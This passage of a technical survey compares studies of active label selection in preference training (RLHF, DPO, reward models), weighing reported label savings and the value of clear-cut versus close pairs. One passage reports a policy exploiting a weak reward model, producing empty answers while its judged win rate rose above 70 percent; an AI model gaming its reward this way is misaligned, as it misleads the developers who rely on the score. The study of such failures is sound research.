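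Some of this saving may be specific to the pool, which contains only about 14,000 distinct posts, so each post appears six to seven times on average. Random selection therefore kept drawing posts it had already covered. A developer could avoid most of this repetition without a model of uncertainty, by drawing one comparison per post until the posts run out. Melo and colleagues found that both parts of their rule contribute, so variety probably doesn't explain the whole saving. But a developer who has a fresh prompt for every label would gain less from the bonus.

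### Gains with simulated labellers

Dwaracherla and colleagues reported a much larger effect in the same year. They train only the reward model and keep the policy, Gemini Nano, fixed. For each random prompt, their algorithm picks two of 100 responses for a simulated labeller, built on the larger Gemini Pro, to compare. To measure progress, they have Nano write 100 responses to a new prompt, take the one the reward model scores highest, and compute how likely the simulated labeller is to prefer it to a single ordinary response.

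Averaged over five runs, double Thompson sampling needed about a tenth of the labels to match the win rate that random selection reached after 30,000 labels. It also did much better than a rule that favoured responses with high predicted scores but ignored uncertainty. Infomax, which uses uncertainty by picking the pair with the greatest variance, did very well at first but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling, so the choice between uncertainty-based rules also made a large difference.

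There are two reasons to be careful with the tenfold figure. First, the test suits double Thompson sampling unusually well, because the rule concentrates its labels on contenders for the best of 100 responses, and in the test the reward model has to pick the best of 100 responses. Second, all the win-rate curves level off. On a nearly flat curve, random selection needs many more labels to make up a small difference in win rate, so the ratio of label counts can be large even when the resulting models differ little. Dwaracherla and colleagues attribute the levelling off to the reward model's limited capacity, but using only the latest 3,200 labels in each update may also contribute.

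Muldrew and colleagues tested their rules on policies trained with DPO, using far fewer labels. One policy, with 774 million parameters, completed film reviews in a positive tone, and the other, with 805 million, summarised Reddit posts. GPT-4 supplied the labels and judged the results. For each batch of 128 labels, the certainty rule selected the pairs with the largest implicit reward margins from a pool of 2,000 to 4,000. The table gives average win rates over nine runs, in percent.

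| Task and number of labels | Random | Entropy | Certainty | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 256 | 76 | 74 | 82 | 81 |
| Reviews, 512 | 84 | 84 | 87 | 89 |
| Reviews, 768 | 88 | 89 | 90 | 92 |
| Summaries, 256 | 55 | 57 | 56 | 55 |
| Summaries, 384 | 55 | 56 | 58 | 59 |
| Summaries, 512 | 56 | 58 | 60 | 59 |

The opponent was the starting model for the reviews and a human-written summary for the posts. Choosing prompts by entropy alone did about as well as random selection. Choosing pairs by certainty helped by a few points, and several of these differences are well outside the margin of error; the 4-point lead at 512 summaries, for instance, is about 2.7 standard errors. On the reviews, the combined rule with 512 labels did slightly better than random selection with 768, so it needed about a third fewer labels.

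Muldrew and colleagues preferred pairs with large margins to catch confident mistakes, and their certainty rule did pick many pairs that the policy had confidently misranked. On the reviews, the rule's lead shrank from 6 points at 256 labels to 2 at 768, as one would expect if such mistakes became rarer, but on the summaries its lead grew.

### The tenfold gain with a 9-billion-parameter policy

In 2026, Asghari and colleagues updated the reward model and the policy in a single loop. The policy started as a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on example answers but not on comparisons. They had 200,000 training prompts, each used for one label, and measured the win rate against the starting policy on another 1,000 prompts. With fewer than 20,000 simulated labels, their full method reached a win rate that offline training on the starting policy's responses needed more than 200,000 labels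 to reach.

This is the most striking result in the field, but it compares two methods that differ in several ways. One of them is what Asghari and colleagues call the affirmative nudge. For an ordered pair of responses, their update raises or lowers the probability of the first response in proportion to

p − 1/2 + ε

where p is the reward model's estimate of the chance that the first response is preferred and ε is a small positive number. They apply the update to each pair in both orders. If p is 0.73, then without the nudge the better response gets a push of 0.23 and the worse one a push of −0.23. With ε at 0.05, to take an invented value, the pushes become 0.28 and −0.18. Earlier online methods improved for a while and then collapsed, or as Asghari and colleagues put it, they "tank". The nudge prevented this without a lower learning rate. They don't explain in detail why it works, but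 lowering the probability of a response doesn't determine which other responses become more likely, so it is plausible that a slight bias towards pushing up makes training more stable.

The four methods they compare differ as follows:

| | Offline | Periodic | Online | Information-directed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy that writes the responses | Starting policy | Retrained every 400 batches | Current policy | Current policy |
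| Affirmative nudge | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Policy also trains on the best and worst of 16 responses | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pair sent to the labeller | Random | Random | Random | Greatest disagreement |

Only the comparison between the last two columns tests selection, because both methods generate 16 responses to each prompt and update the policy in the same way. Their reward models differ slightly, because the information-directed method puts a small neural network on top of the language model where the online method uses a single linear layer. Asghari and colleagues report that the small network didn't help the other methods, so this difference is unlikely to explain the gap.

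The tenfold figure people quote compares the first column with the last, so it isn't the gain from selection alone. Asghari and colleagues plot win rates for all four methods, and the information-directed method does best, but they don't report how many fewer labels it needs than online training. A newsletter article, *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, describes the periodic and online methods as helping without closing the gap. Asghari and colleagues conclude that online learning and uncertainty-guided exploration "each offer enormous gains". Selection therefore does seem to reduce the number of labels needed, by a factor between one and ten. For example, if online training with random pairs needed 60,000 labels to reach the same win rate, selection would account for a factor of three and everything else for a little more than three.

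### From ten to a thousand

Asghari and colleagues also project that a million labels, chosen by their method, would match a billion labels in offline training. This thousandfold gain comes from fitting a curve to each method's win rate w after n labels:

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 (n/a)^(−b)

Here a is the number of labels at which the curve passes through 50 percent, and b determines how quickly the loss rate, 1 − w, falls. Multiplying the number of labels by ten divides the loss rate by 10^b.

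Let a₁ and b₁ be the values for the information-directed method, and a₂ and b₂ those for offline training. To find the number m of offline labels that gives the same win rate as n chosen ones, set the two curves equal:

(n/a₁)^b₁ = (m/a₂)^b₂

m = a₂ (n/a₁)^(b₁/b₂)

The gain is m/n, which is a constant times

n^(b₁/b₂ − 1)

The gain is the same at any scale if the two exponents are equal, and grows without limit as a power of n if b₁ is larger. In the published figures, n grows by a factor of 50 between 20,000 and one million labels, and the gain grows by a factor of about 100. The power is therefore log 100 / log 50, or about 1.18, which makes b₁ about 2.2 times b₂. Each doubling of the labels then multiplies the gain by about 2.3.

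A modest error in that ratio would change the projection a lot. Starting from a tenfold gain at 20,000 labels, the projected gain at one million would be about 230 with a ratio of 1.8 and about 3,500 with a ratio of 2.5. The offline run ends at 200,000 labels, and the projection for offline training extends to 5,000 times that number. At 20,000 chosen labels, the experiment could have directly measured a gain of at most about ten.

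The formula also assumes that both methods approach a win rate of 100 percent. Offline training collects labels only on responses from the starting policy, so it could level off well below that, and then no number of labels would bring it up to the information-directed method's win rate. The information-directed method could level off too, as all the methods did in the earlier experiment by Dwaracherla and colleagues, and the gain would then no longer grow as the formula predicts. The thousandfold figure is an extrapolation, and like the tenfold figure it reflects the combined effect of all the changes.

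### No consistent gain in online DPO

Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, found no benefit from active selection in online DPO. They trained four policies, with between 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, on prompts about harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions. Their active method was the combined rule from Muldrew and colleagues, which selects prompts by entropy and then pairs by certainty. Active and random selection used the same number of labels and training steps. The labels came from one of six models, either a reward model (DeBERTa, Skywork or Beaver) or one of three versions of GPT-5. They measured win rate against the policy before preference training.

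With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 as policy, random selection won under all three GPT-5 judges:

| Judge | Random, win rate in percent | Active, win rate in percent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 49.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 58.1 | 51.6 |
| GPT-5-nano | 53.4 | 49.1 |

Under two of the judges, the policy trained on actively selected pairs did no better than its starting point. Random selection has the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations of policy, judge and prompt type that Oh and colleagues report. Active selection leads in the other ten, but by 2 points or less in four of them.

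In the remaining six, at least one of the random runs appears to have gone badly wrong. Oh and colleagues also measure accuracy on seven standard benchmarks to see whether preference training damages the policy's general abilities. With Gemma-2B as the policy and Beaver as the judge on harmlessness, accuracy fell by an average of 9.55 points under random selection (standard deviation 15.90 over three runs) and rose by an average of 0.06 points under active selection (standard deviation 0.36). The random-selection figures are consistent with two runs that each lost less than half a point and one that lost about 28 points.

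Such a collapse can be hard to see in the win rate. In one series of checkpoints from Gemma-2B and Beaver, the average answer was 206 characters long at first, but by step 500 all 16 sampled answers were empty. The win rate measured by Beaver had still risen above 70 percent.

Oh and colleagues suggest that active selection may make training more stable in fragile cases like this one, but the evidence is weak. If one run in three collapsed regardless of how the pairs were chosen, all three active runs would still avoid collapse about 30 percent of the time. With Llama-3.2-3B, the DeBERTa judge and general instructions, accuracy rose by 1.11 points under random selection but fell by 9.42 under active selection. Average losses of more than nine points occur in six of the 27 combinations under random selection and in three under active selection. With three runs each, that difference is too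 small to establish whether active selection makes training more stable.

Active selection also took longer. One cycle of choosing pairs, labelling them and updating the policy took about 181 seconds on an H200 graphics card, 20.2 times as long as the roughly 9 seconds for random selection. Human labelling is so slow that most developers would accept the extra three minutes, but only if active selection reduced the number of labels they needed. Gleave and Irving, for instance, assume that a person needs five minutes to compare two summaries, so 100,000 comparisons would take one person four years.

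### Labels on steps of mathematical reasoning

In a related task, a labeller reads a worked solution to a mathematics problem and marks the first wrong step. A process reward model learns from these labels to judge each step of a solution. Labelling takes a lot of work because the labeller has to follow the whole argument. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such a model could choose its own training data, with the reasoning model QwQ-32B as the labeller.

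ActPRM puts an ensemble of small networks on one 7-billion-parameter model. It selects a solution for labelling if, at any step up to the first predicted error, the average prediction is less than 95 percent confident or the predictions have a standard deviation above 0.005. With labels for half of a pool of 100,000 solutions, it matched the result of labelling the whole pool, an average score of 0.673 on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first error in a solution. Random selection with the same number of labels scored 3.3 points lower. Using both criteria worked better than using either alone.

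The baseline in this experiment is a little weak. Duan and colleagues represent random selection at half the budget with a checkpoint from halfway through training on the full pool, instead of training a separate model. They also picked the two thresholds from a grid of twelve settings using the same benchmark, though most of the other settings beat the baseline too.

A second experiment is more convincing. Duan and colleagues applied the rule to about 1.06 million new solutions, and it kept 563,030. They drew 256,000 at random from those and 256,000 at random from the whole pool, had the same model label both sets, and continued training from the same checkpoint on each. The model trained on the selected solutions did consistently better. The rule had kept 53 percent of the pool, so about half of the set drawn from the whole pool would have passed it too, and the gain came from replacing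 the other half.

### Why the results differ

These experiments differ in several ways at once, so comparing any two of them doesn't isolate a single cause. Together, though, they make some explanations much less likely than others.

| Test | Source of labels | What the rule chooses | What learns from the labels | Result against random selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gleave and Irving | People | One of 16 existing comparisons | Reward model, 0.4 billion parameters | No significant gain |
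| Melo and colleagues | People | Existing comparisons, with varied prompts | Reward model on a base of 7 to 140 billion | 31 to 68 percent fewer labels |
| Dwaracherla and colleagues | Simulated labeller | Two of 100 responses | Reward model on Gemini Nano | About 90 percent fewer labels |
| Muldrew and colleagues | GPT-4 | Prompts, pairs or both | Policy, 0.8 billion | Win rate 1 to 6 points higher for pairs |
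| Duan and colleagues | QwQ-32B | Worked solutions | Process reward model, 7 billion | About half the labels |
| Asghari and colleagues | Simulated labeller | Two of 16 responses | Reward model and policy, 9 billion | Gain without a stated ratio |
| Oh and colleagues | Reward models and GPT-5 | Prompts, then pairs | Policy, 1.7 to 7 billion | No consistent gain |

Model size is a poor explanation. Oh and colleagues argue that modern models learn so much in pretraining that they need little steering, which leaves selection little to improve. But the 9-billion-parameter Gemma policy is larger than any of theirs, and selection seems to have helped it. Melo and colleagues tested size directly, using base models with 7, 70 and 140 billion parameters. Their method saved 31 to 33 percent of the labels on the Reddit posts at every size, while BALD alone saved none. Melo and colleagues trained only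 reward models, though, so these results don't show what would happen with a much larger policy.

Weak judges don't explain the conflict either, because random selection also beat active selection when GPT-5 was the judge. Weak judges do account for much of the damage that Oh and colleagues observed, since a policy can learn to exploit a reward model that accepts empty answers, but no such collapse occurred with GPT-5.

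The quality of the uncertainty estimates probably matters more. Duan and colleagues found that results improved as they added networks to the ensemble, up to about 32. Asghari and colleagues use 100, with fixed random networks to keep them different, which Gleave and Irving's ensembles lacked. Dwaracherla and colleagues confirmed that their ensemble predicted several choices jointly much better than a single model did, whereas Gleave and Irving found only a weak link between disagreement and error. Melo and colleagues' results complicate this account. Their ensemble was no use on its own for the Reddit posts, and the savings came from adding variety to the batches it chose. The ensemble may therefore have been adequate and its batches too repetitive.

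Another explanation, from Oh and colleagues, is that responses from the current policy are already so informative that a random pair is hard to improve on. Asghari and colleagues' results count against this as a general rule, because their online method also draws random pairs from the current policy and still does worse than the information-directed one. A large set of responses to the same prompt can make selection more valuable, because many possible pairs differ only in wording and random selection will waste some labels on them. Gleave and Irving had already warned that a fixed pool of existing comparisons might understate the benefit of active selection.

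The results also depend on whether the rule chooses prompts or pairs of responses. Dwaracherla and colleagues and Asghari and colleagues choose only which two responses to compare, not which prompts to use. Muldrew and colleagues got their gains from choosing pairs, and almost nothing from choosing prompts by entropy. Melo and colleagues did benefit from choosing prompts, but they chose them for variety. The evidence against selecting prompts therefore applies mostly to selecting them by the policy's entropy, which is the first stage of the rule that Oh and colleagues tested.

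Their second stage selects confident predictions, whereas the ensemble methods select for disagreement. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one active rule. Their result is good evidence that this rule doesn't help in online DPO with current small models, but weak evidence about ensembles. *CoAct* (2026) includes a baseline called "preference certainty", credited to Muldrew and colleagues, but it picks the pairs with the lowest certainty, the reverse of the original rule. That baseline's score therefore isn't evidence for or against the original.

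The results may also differ because of what the labels train. In DPO, the policy learns directly from each labelled pair, so the pair has to be both informative about people's preferences and a good example to learn from. A reward model separates these two requirements. Asghari and colleagues use each label to improve the reward model, which then scores many unlabelled responses that the policy also learns from. They report that the methods they tried without a reward model were not competitive. This would help explain why the largest savings come from experiments with a reward model and the clearest failure from one without, although Gleave and Irving's null result doesn't fit the pattern.

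### Human labels and simulated ones

The results in the table also differ between human and simulated labels. Noise may not explain the difference, because active selection worked very well with the simulated labeller of Dwaracherla and colleagues, which is noisy too. When asked the same question twice, it gives the same answer only about 62 percent of the time, which is near the bottom of the usual range for agreement between people.

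The form of the noise could matter more than the amount. A simulated labeller of this kind follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly. The reward model makes the same assumption, so with enough labels it can learn the labeller's preferences almost exactly, and disagreement within the ensemble reflects what remains to be learned. Human choices depend on who is answering and how carefully they read, and some of that variation doesn't fit any single set of scores. An ensemble that assumes a single set may assign high model uncertainty to comparisons that more labels would not resolve. In the mathematical task, by contrast, a step is usually either right or wrong, so the model's uncertainty about a label is more likely to mean that it has something to learn.

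*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) includes a test with human labels, though on simulated control tasks rather than language. The researchers designed their active method for labels from a single source and ran their main experiments with a simulated labeller that always prefers the behaviour with the higher total reward. With labels from many crowd workers, no method's active version beat its random version, and none of the methods predicted the workers' choices well. The researchers leave adapting their method to several labellers for future work. One approach, described by Liu and colleagues, is to choose the comparison and the labeller together, because the same comparison can be much more informative when one person answers it than when another does.

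For language models, the evidence from human labels comes from Gleave and Irving and from Melo and colleagues, who used the same collection of summary comparisons. Both measured how well a reward model predicts human choices, but neither used the reward model to train a policy. Active selection clearly reduced the number of human labels needed in only one case, by about a third on the Reddit posts. That reduction is much smaller than the tenfold gains with simulated labellers, and it required selecting for varied prompts as well as for uncertainty.

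## Do clear-cut or closely matched pairs teach more?

Evenly matched pairs give the most Fisher information per label, so on statistical grounds a developer should pay to label those pairs. In several experiments since 2025, however, policies learned more when one response in each pair was much worse than the other. Much of this conflict arises because a pair that gives a reward model little information can still be a good example for training a policy directly.

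### Looking for a large gap

Melikidze and colleagues ran the broadest comparison. Thirty models with between 0.5 and 671 billion parameters answer each prompt, so the answers range from excellent to useless. For each batch of 64 prompts, an ensemble of 20 small networks scores every response, and a selection rule picks two responses per prompt. A judge model then labels each pair, and the ensemble trains on all the labels collected so far. After about 60,000 prompts, the researchers set the ensemble aside and train a new policy (using DPO) and a new reward model on the selected pairs. Both start from Tülu 3 SFT, an open 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned only on example answers.

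The rules work with a range for each response, which is the ensemble's average score plus or minus a multiple of its standard deviation. Suppose five responses have these ranges:

| Response | Average score | Range |
|---|---|---|
| A, from a strong model | 3.0 | 2.5 to 3.5 |
| B, from a strong model | 2.8 | 2.3 to 3.3 |
| C, from an erratic model | 0 | −1.5 to 1.5 |
| D, from an erratic model | −0.5 | −2 to 1 |
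| E, from a poor model | −3.0 | −3.5 to −2.5 |

InfoMax picks the pair whose outcome is least certain. That is C and D, since C's chance of winning could be anywhere from 8 to 97 percent. Double Thompson sampling looks for the best response twice and ends up with A and B. DRTS (double reversed Thompson sampling), a new rule, reverses the second search:

1. Draw a random score from each response's range and take the response with the highest.
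2. Draw new scores and take the response with the lowest.
3. If the two are the same, redraw as in double Thompson sampling.

In the example, DRTS compares A or B with E. The other new rule, DeltaUCB, picks the pair whose scores could be furthest apart given their ranges, without any random draws. This is usually the response with the highest upper limit and the one with the lowest lower limit, here A and E. The rule still explores a little. If D's range went down to −4, DeltaUCB would compare A with D, which would test whether D is really that bad.

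The predicted chance that A beats E is about 99.75 percent, so a label on this pair provides Fisher information of about 0.0025, a hundredth of what an even pair provides. If information were the only reason to label a pair, this one would be a very poor choice.

### What the gap was worth

The table shows the judge's average grades (1 to 5 scale) for the two responses in each selected pair, and the gains over the starting model (0 to 1 scale). The downstream gain is the average over GSM8K, IFEval, TruthfulQA and AlpacaEval 2.

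| Rule | Better response | Worse response | Downstream gain | Without AlpacaEval 2 | RewardBench 2 gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.52 | 3.56 | 0.046 | 0.036 | 0.278 |
| Best of four | 4.75 | 3.81 | 0.036 | 0.025 | 0.287 |
| InfoMax | 3.67 | 3.16 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 4.86 | 4.58 | 0.023 | 0.019 | 0.224 |
| Best against worst of 30 | 4.93 | 1.61 | 0.111 | 0.052 | 0.318 |
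| DRTS | 4.75 | 1.97 | 0.127 | 0.083 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 4.71 | 2.11 | 0.120 | 0.067 | 0.339 |
| DeltaQwen | 4.55 | 2.92 | 0.137 | 0.077 | 0.100 |

"Best of four" grades four random responses and pairs the best with one of the others. DeltaQwen always pairs a response from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model and assumes the larger model's response is better, so it needs no labels.

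The four rules that produce large gaps did much better downstream than the four that don't. A policy trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by DRTS or DeltaUCB did better than one trained on 60,000 random pairs. Reward models improved more gradually and needed about 40,000 selected pairs to match those trained on a full dataset built without active selection.

AlpacaEval 2 accounts for 0.046 of DRTS's 0.081 downstream lead over random selection. Without that benchmark, the gain from DRTS is still more than twice the gain from random pairs, but the lead shrinks to 0.047, most of it from TruthfulQA.

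The headline gains are also somewhat inflated. When Melikidze and colleagues repeated the selection with five random seeds, the downstream gains averaged 0.114 for DRTS and 0.101 for DeltaUCB, still far above random selection. But the RewardBench 2 gains averaged 0.277 and 0.282, practically the same as the 0.278 from random pairs. They had tried twelve ensemble settings for each active rule and kept the ones that did best on these same tests, which may explain part of the drop from the headline figures. The evidence that large gaps help is strong for policies trained with DPO but not for reward models.

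Even for policies, the advantage depends on the training method. SimPO, a relative of DPO, uses the average log-probability per token and does not compare the policy with the starting model. It gained 0.166 from random pairs and 0.181 from DRTS pairs, a difference no larger than the standard deviation between SimPO runs with different seeds. Switching from DPO to SimPO therefore helped more on average than switching from random pairs to DRTS, but this also depends on AlpacaEval 2. Without that test, DPO with DRTS pairs gained 0.083, while SimPO with random pairs gained 0.057.

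### Why a predictable label can still move a policy

Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, work out how one step of DPO changes the probability of a response. To a first approximation, the change is proportional to

true chance of winning − chance of winning implied by the policy

At the start of DPO, the policy implies that each response in a pair has a 50 percent chance of winning. The average push toward a response is its true win rate minus that 50 percent, so a response that wins 95 percent of the time gets a push of 0.45, and one that wins 55 percent of the time gets 0.05.

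The pushes also differ in reliability. Each label moves the close pair by 0.5 in either direction, and the standard deviation of that push is about 0.50, ten times the average. For the clear pair, the standard deviation is about 0.22, half the average. A developer would need roughly 420 labels on close pairs like this one to get a push as reliable as the one from a single label on the clear pair. Fisher information measures how precisely labels estimate the size of a gap, but for a policy at the start of training, the direction of the gap matters more.

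This advantage disappears once the policy implies a 95 percent chance of winning for the response that wins 95 percent of the time, because the average update from the pair is then zero. Clear pairs should therefore help most in short runs on a fixed dataset, which is the setup in most experiments in this area. The calculation also treats each response separately. Kim and colleagues found that when they trained on many pairs at once, updates for similar responses interfered with one another, and many preferred responses became less likely.

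### Why the most uncertain pairs failed

InfoMax did worse than random selection downstream, although Asghari and colleagues credit a very similar rule with large gains. The pool of responses explains much of this. Melikidze and colleagues found that recent large models consistently earned near-perfect grades, so the ensemble had little uncertainty about their responses. Small, older models sometimes wrote a good answer and often failed, so InfoMax kept selecting their responses. The preferred responses in its pairs averaged a grade of only 3.67, compared with 4.52 for random selection, and DPO then trained the policy towards those mediocre answers. With IPO, another relative of DPO, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 76 percent to almost zero.

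In Asghari and colleagues' system, the current policy writes all the candidate responses, so the selection rule can't favour responses from weak models. The system also has a separate reward model, so the labeller can see uncertain pairs while the policy learns from clear-cut ones, which offline DPO doesn't allow. For reward models, InfoMax's gain of 0.297 on RewardBench 2 was at least as large as random selection's, which fits this explanation.

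The two rules also measure uncertainty differently. Suppose three ensemble members give one response scores of 1, 2 and 3, and the other 0, 1 and 2. Each member scores the first response exactly 1 higher, so their predicted choices don't vary. InfoMax, as Melikidze and colleagues define it, combines the separate score ranges of the two responses and puts the first response's chance of winning anywhere between 35 and 93 percent. It can therefore select a pair for labelling even when the members' predictions are identical. A penalty during training keeps the members' scores centred on zero, which should reduce the problem.

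### A worse rival or a better answer?

DeltaQwen is based on a theory from Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025). In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, they argue that a policy can learn from the gap between two responses even when it already writes better ones. Their simplest test counted bold section headings. Llama 3.2 3B used 5.9 per answer on average, and training it to imitate answers with three headings lowered this to 4.4. But when they used DPO to make it prefer three headings to two, the average rose to 81.1, and nearly every word became a heading. When they reversed the preference, the average dropped from the original 5.9 to 1.1. The pairs taught the policy which way to change but not when to stop, which is a reason to be careful with gaps that always point the same way.

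They then applied the idea to general training. They paired answers from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model with answers from the 1.5-billion-parameter version and trained Tülu 3 SFT to prefer the larger model's. Tülu 3 SFT's average score on eleven tests rose from 57.2 to 63.4. Training on the original Tülu 3 preference data, which used much larger models and about $10,000 worth of GPT-4o grading, gave 63.0. Using GPT-4o to label the Qwen pairs added little. It picked the larger model's answer in 80.5 percent of pairs, and training on its choices instead gave 62.9.

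A proof for logistic regression suggests how this can work. In the proof, a model is a direction in a space with many dimensions, and it is more accurate the closer that direction is to the true one. Suppose the student's direction has a cosine of 0.5 with the true direction, and those of two weaker teachers have cosines of 0.3 and 0.1. Subtracting the weaker teacher's direction from the better teacher's leaves a component of 0.2 in the true direction. The difference also contains the teachers' errors, but in a space with so many dimensions these are nearly at right angles to the student's errors, so they do little harm if training stops early enough.

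Geng and colleagues also trained Tülu on all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models. Gains grew with the gap between the paired models' average grades until it reached about 0.55 on a scale from 1 to 5, then levelled off. The quality of the preferred response mattered less once it matched Tülu's own level. Training Tülu to prefer the 72-billion-parameter model's answers over those of the 32-billion or 14-billion model made it worse. In both pairings, the answers were close in quality and much better than Tülu's own. The probability of both the preferred and the rejected answers fell during training, so Tülu may have been learning to avoid good behaviour.

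Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, started from the same Tülu model and concluded that the preferred response matters most. They show that, if preferred and rejected responses are drawn independently, the policy that minimises the DPO loss gives each response a probability proportional to

π₀ × (frequency among preferred responses ÷ frequency among rejected responses)^(1/β)

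Once the rejected responses are clearly bad, making them worse changes this ratio mainly for bad responses and hardly at all for good ones.

Their cleanest experiment kept the preferred responses the same and changed only the rejected ones. Widening the gap from 1.34 to 4.51 points on a reward model's scale raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rate by 0.8 points, and widening it from 1.92 to 3.54 raised the win rate by 1.4. Improving the preferred responses while keeping the gap similar raised it by 7.1 and 8.7 points. Improving them helped less on other tests, adding 0.7 and 2.8 points on GSM8K.

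The two studies' findings about the gap are easy to reconcile. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a difference of 1.34 already means the better response wins 79 percent of the time. Pan and colleagues mostly compared moderate gaps with large ones, while Geng and colleagues included pairs with almost no gap, where widening it helps. The disagreement about preferred responses is harder to resolve, but the choice of tests may explain part of it.

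The results of Melikidze and colleagues fit neither account well. DRTS and the best-of-four rule have equally good preferred responses, with an average grade of 4.75, and best of four has a gap of 0.94, well past the point where gains should level off. Yet DRTS gained more than three times as much, so good preferred responses weren't enough. When the pool contained only the 15 largest models, DRTS gained 0.017, compared with 0.112 for the full pool and 0.090 for a pool of the five largest and five smallest.

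Consistency is a likely explanation. In random pairs, the better answer can come from almost any model, so the gaps may be large but vary in direction. Geng and colleagues measured the average difference between the same two models, which pushes the policy the same way on most prompts. DRTS also tends to pair strong models with weak ones. The drawback is that a reward model trained on only one kind of contrast learns little about others, as DeltaQwen's gain of only 0.100 on RewardBench 2 shows.

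### Variation across a prompt's responses

A developer can also look for gaps before choosing a pair, by finding prompts whose responses differ a lot. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, generate five responses to each prompt, use an existing reward model to predict the choice for every pair, and compute

preference variance = average of (p − ½)² = ¼ − average of p(1 − p)

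The second form shows that this ranking is exactly the reverse of ranking prompts by average Fisher information. The score is 0 if all the responses are equally good, and it cannot exceed 0.25.

Preference variance differs from the simplest gap rule, which uses only the difference between the highest and lowest reward. If four responses are equally good and the fifth is 10 points worse, the gap is 10, but six of the ten pairs are ties, so the preference variance is 0.10. If two responses score 3 and three score 0, the gap is 3 but the variance is 0.12. In six tests with different reward models and datasets, the half of the prompts with the highest variance gave length-controlled win rates 0.4 to 2.1 points higher than the half with the largest gaps.

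The high-variance half did better than random selection for both policies on both datasets tested, by 0.2 to 3.4 points. The low-variance half was only 0.1 to 0.9 points worse than random. The effect is useful but small compared with the differences between pair-selection rules, probably because Guo and colleagues always trained on the best and worst of the five responses. Every half therefore contained the widest gaps available for its prompts.

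Their most quoted result comes from the UltraFeedback dataset. Training on the 10 percent of prompts with the highest variance gave a win rate of 37.0 percent, compared with 36.4 percent for the full dataset. They describe the labels as human, but UltraFeedback's labels came from a language model. They also compare the selected prompts with the full dataset rather than with a random 10 percent, so the result doesn't show how much selection helped.

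Guo and colleagues prove that low preference variance limits the size of the DPO update, but the experiments are better evidence for the rule than this theorem is. The bound as stated is hard to reconcile with the start of training, when the policy implies p = 0.5 for every pair. The policy's preference variance is then zero, but labelled pairs still produce updates. A second version of the bound adds terms for the mismatch between the policy and the reward model, but at that stage those terms will usually exceed 0.25.

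### Examples that are too difficult

Developers can also measure how difficult a pair is, but only once they have its label. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) split a labelled dataset in two, train a model on each half with DPO, and compute each model's loss on the half it hasn't seen. They do this three times and average the results. A difficult pair is one where models trained on similar data still rank the rejected response above the chosen one.

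Removing the most difficult half of UltraFeedback raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model from 12.5 to 28.9 percent, and that of Llama 3 8B from 15.5 to 25.3 percent. Longer answers account for part of the gain, but after correcting for length, the rates still rose from 15.1 to 27.1 percent and from 18.2 to 24.9 percent. Training on the easier half in random order worked about as well as going from easy to difficult, so the benefit came mainly from leaving out the difficult examples.

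Gao and colleagues argue that these examples exceed the model's capacity. In a test with a smaller dataset, the best share of the data to keep rose from 64 percent for a 3-billion-parameter model to 81 percent for a 14-billion-parameter one, as their explanation predicts. Reversing the labels on the most difficult 40 percent of examples didn't prevent the harm, so they concluded that wrong labels weren't the main cause. But that test doesn't rule out label noise, because if two answers are about equally good, neither label is right and reversing it makes no difference.

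This finding seems to contradict Muldrew and colleagues, who look for confident mistakes because correcting them should teach the policy most. The difference may be whether the model can learn from the correction. An untrained policy makes many confident mistakes that a few labels will fix, whereas Gao and colleagues remove mistakes that remain after training on half the dataset.

### Gap, difficulty and uncertainty compared

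The same pair can score high on one of these measures and low on another. In the table, the gap is calculated from the true chance that labellers prefer the first response. Difficulty is the expected loss of a three-member ensemble's average prediction, and uncertainty is the variance of the members' predictions.

| Pair | True chance | Predictions | Gap | Difficulty | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
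| Correct answer and gibberish | 0.98 | 0.98, 0.98, 0.98 | 3.9 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Two equally good poems | 0.50 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Right and wrong tax answers | 0.90 | 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 | 2.2 | 0.69 | 0.107 |
| Short right answer and long wrong one | 0.90 | 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 2.2 | 2.70 | 0 |

The poems and the tax answers are equally difficult, but only the tax answers have a gap worth learning. The last pair has the same gap as the tax answers, but every member of the ensemble gets it wrong, so a rule based on disagreement would never choose it. DeltaUCB might choose it because the predicted gap is large, and the label would then correct a serious error. The filter used by Gao and colleagues would probably discard that label.

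The pairs that Melikidze and colleagues selected also show that choosing uncertain pairs is not the same as choosing pairs with small gaps. InfoMax pairs had an average gap of 0.51, about half that of random pairs but nearly twice that of pairs chosen by double Thompson sampling, which doesn't look for uncertain outcomes.

### Questions that people find easy

With human labellers, another reason to avoid close calls is that people answer clear questions more reliably. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) studied robots that learn what people want by asking them to choose between possible movements. Under earlier methods, the robot asked the question whose answer it was least able to predict. Such a question may compare two almost identical movements, in which case the person doesn't know what to say either.

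They solved this by choosing questions according to expected information gain, which is close to zero for such a question. In simulations and a study with real users, this made the questions easier and the learning faster. The method also stops asking when the expected information no longer justifies another question.

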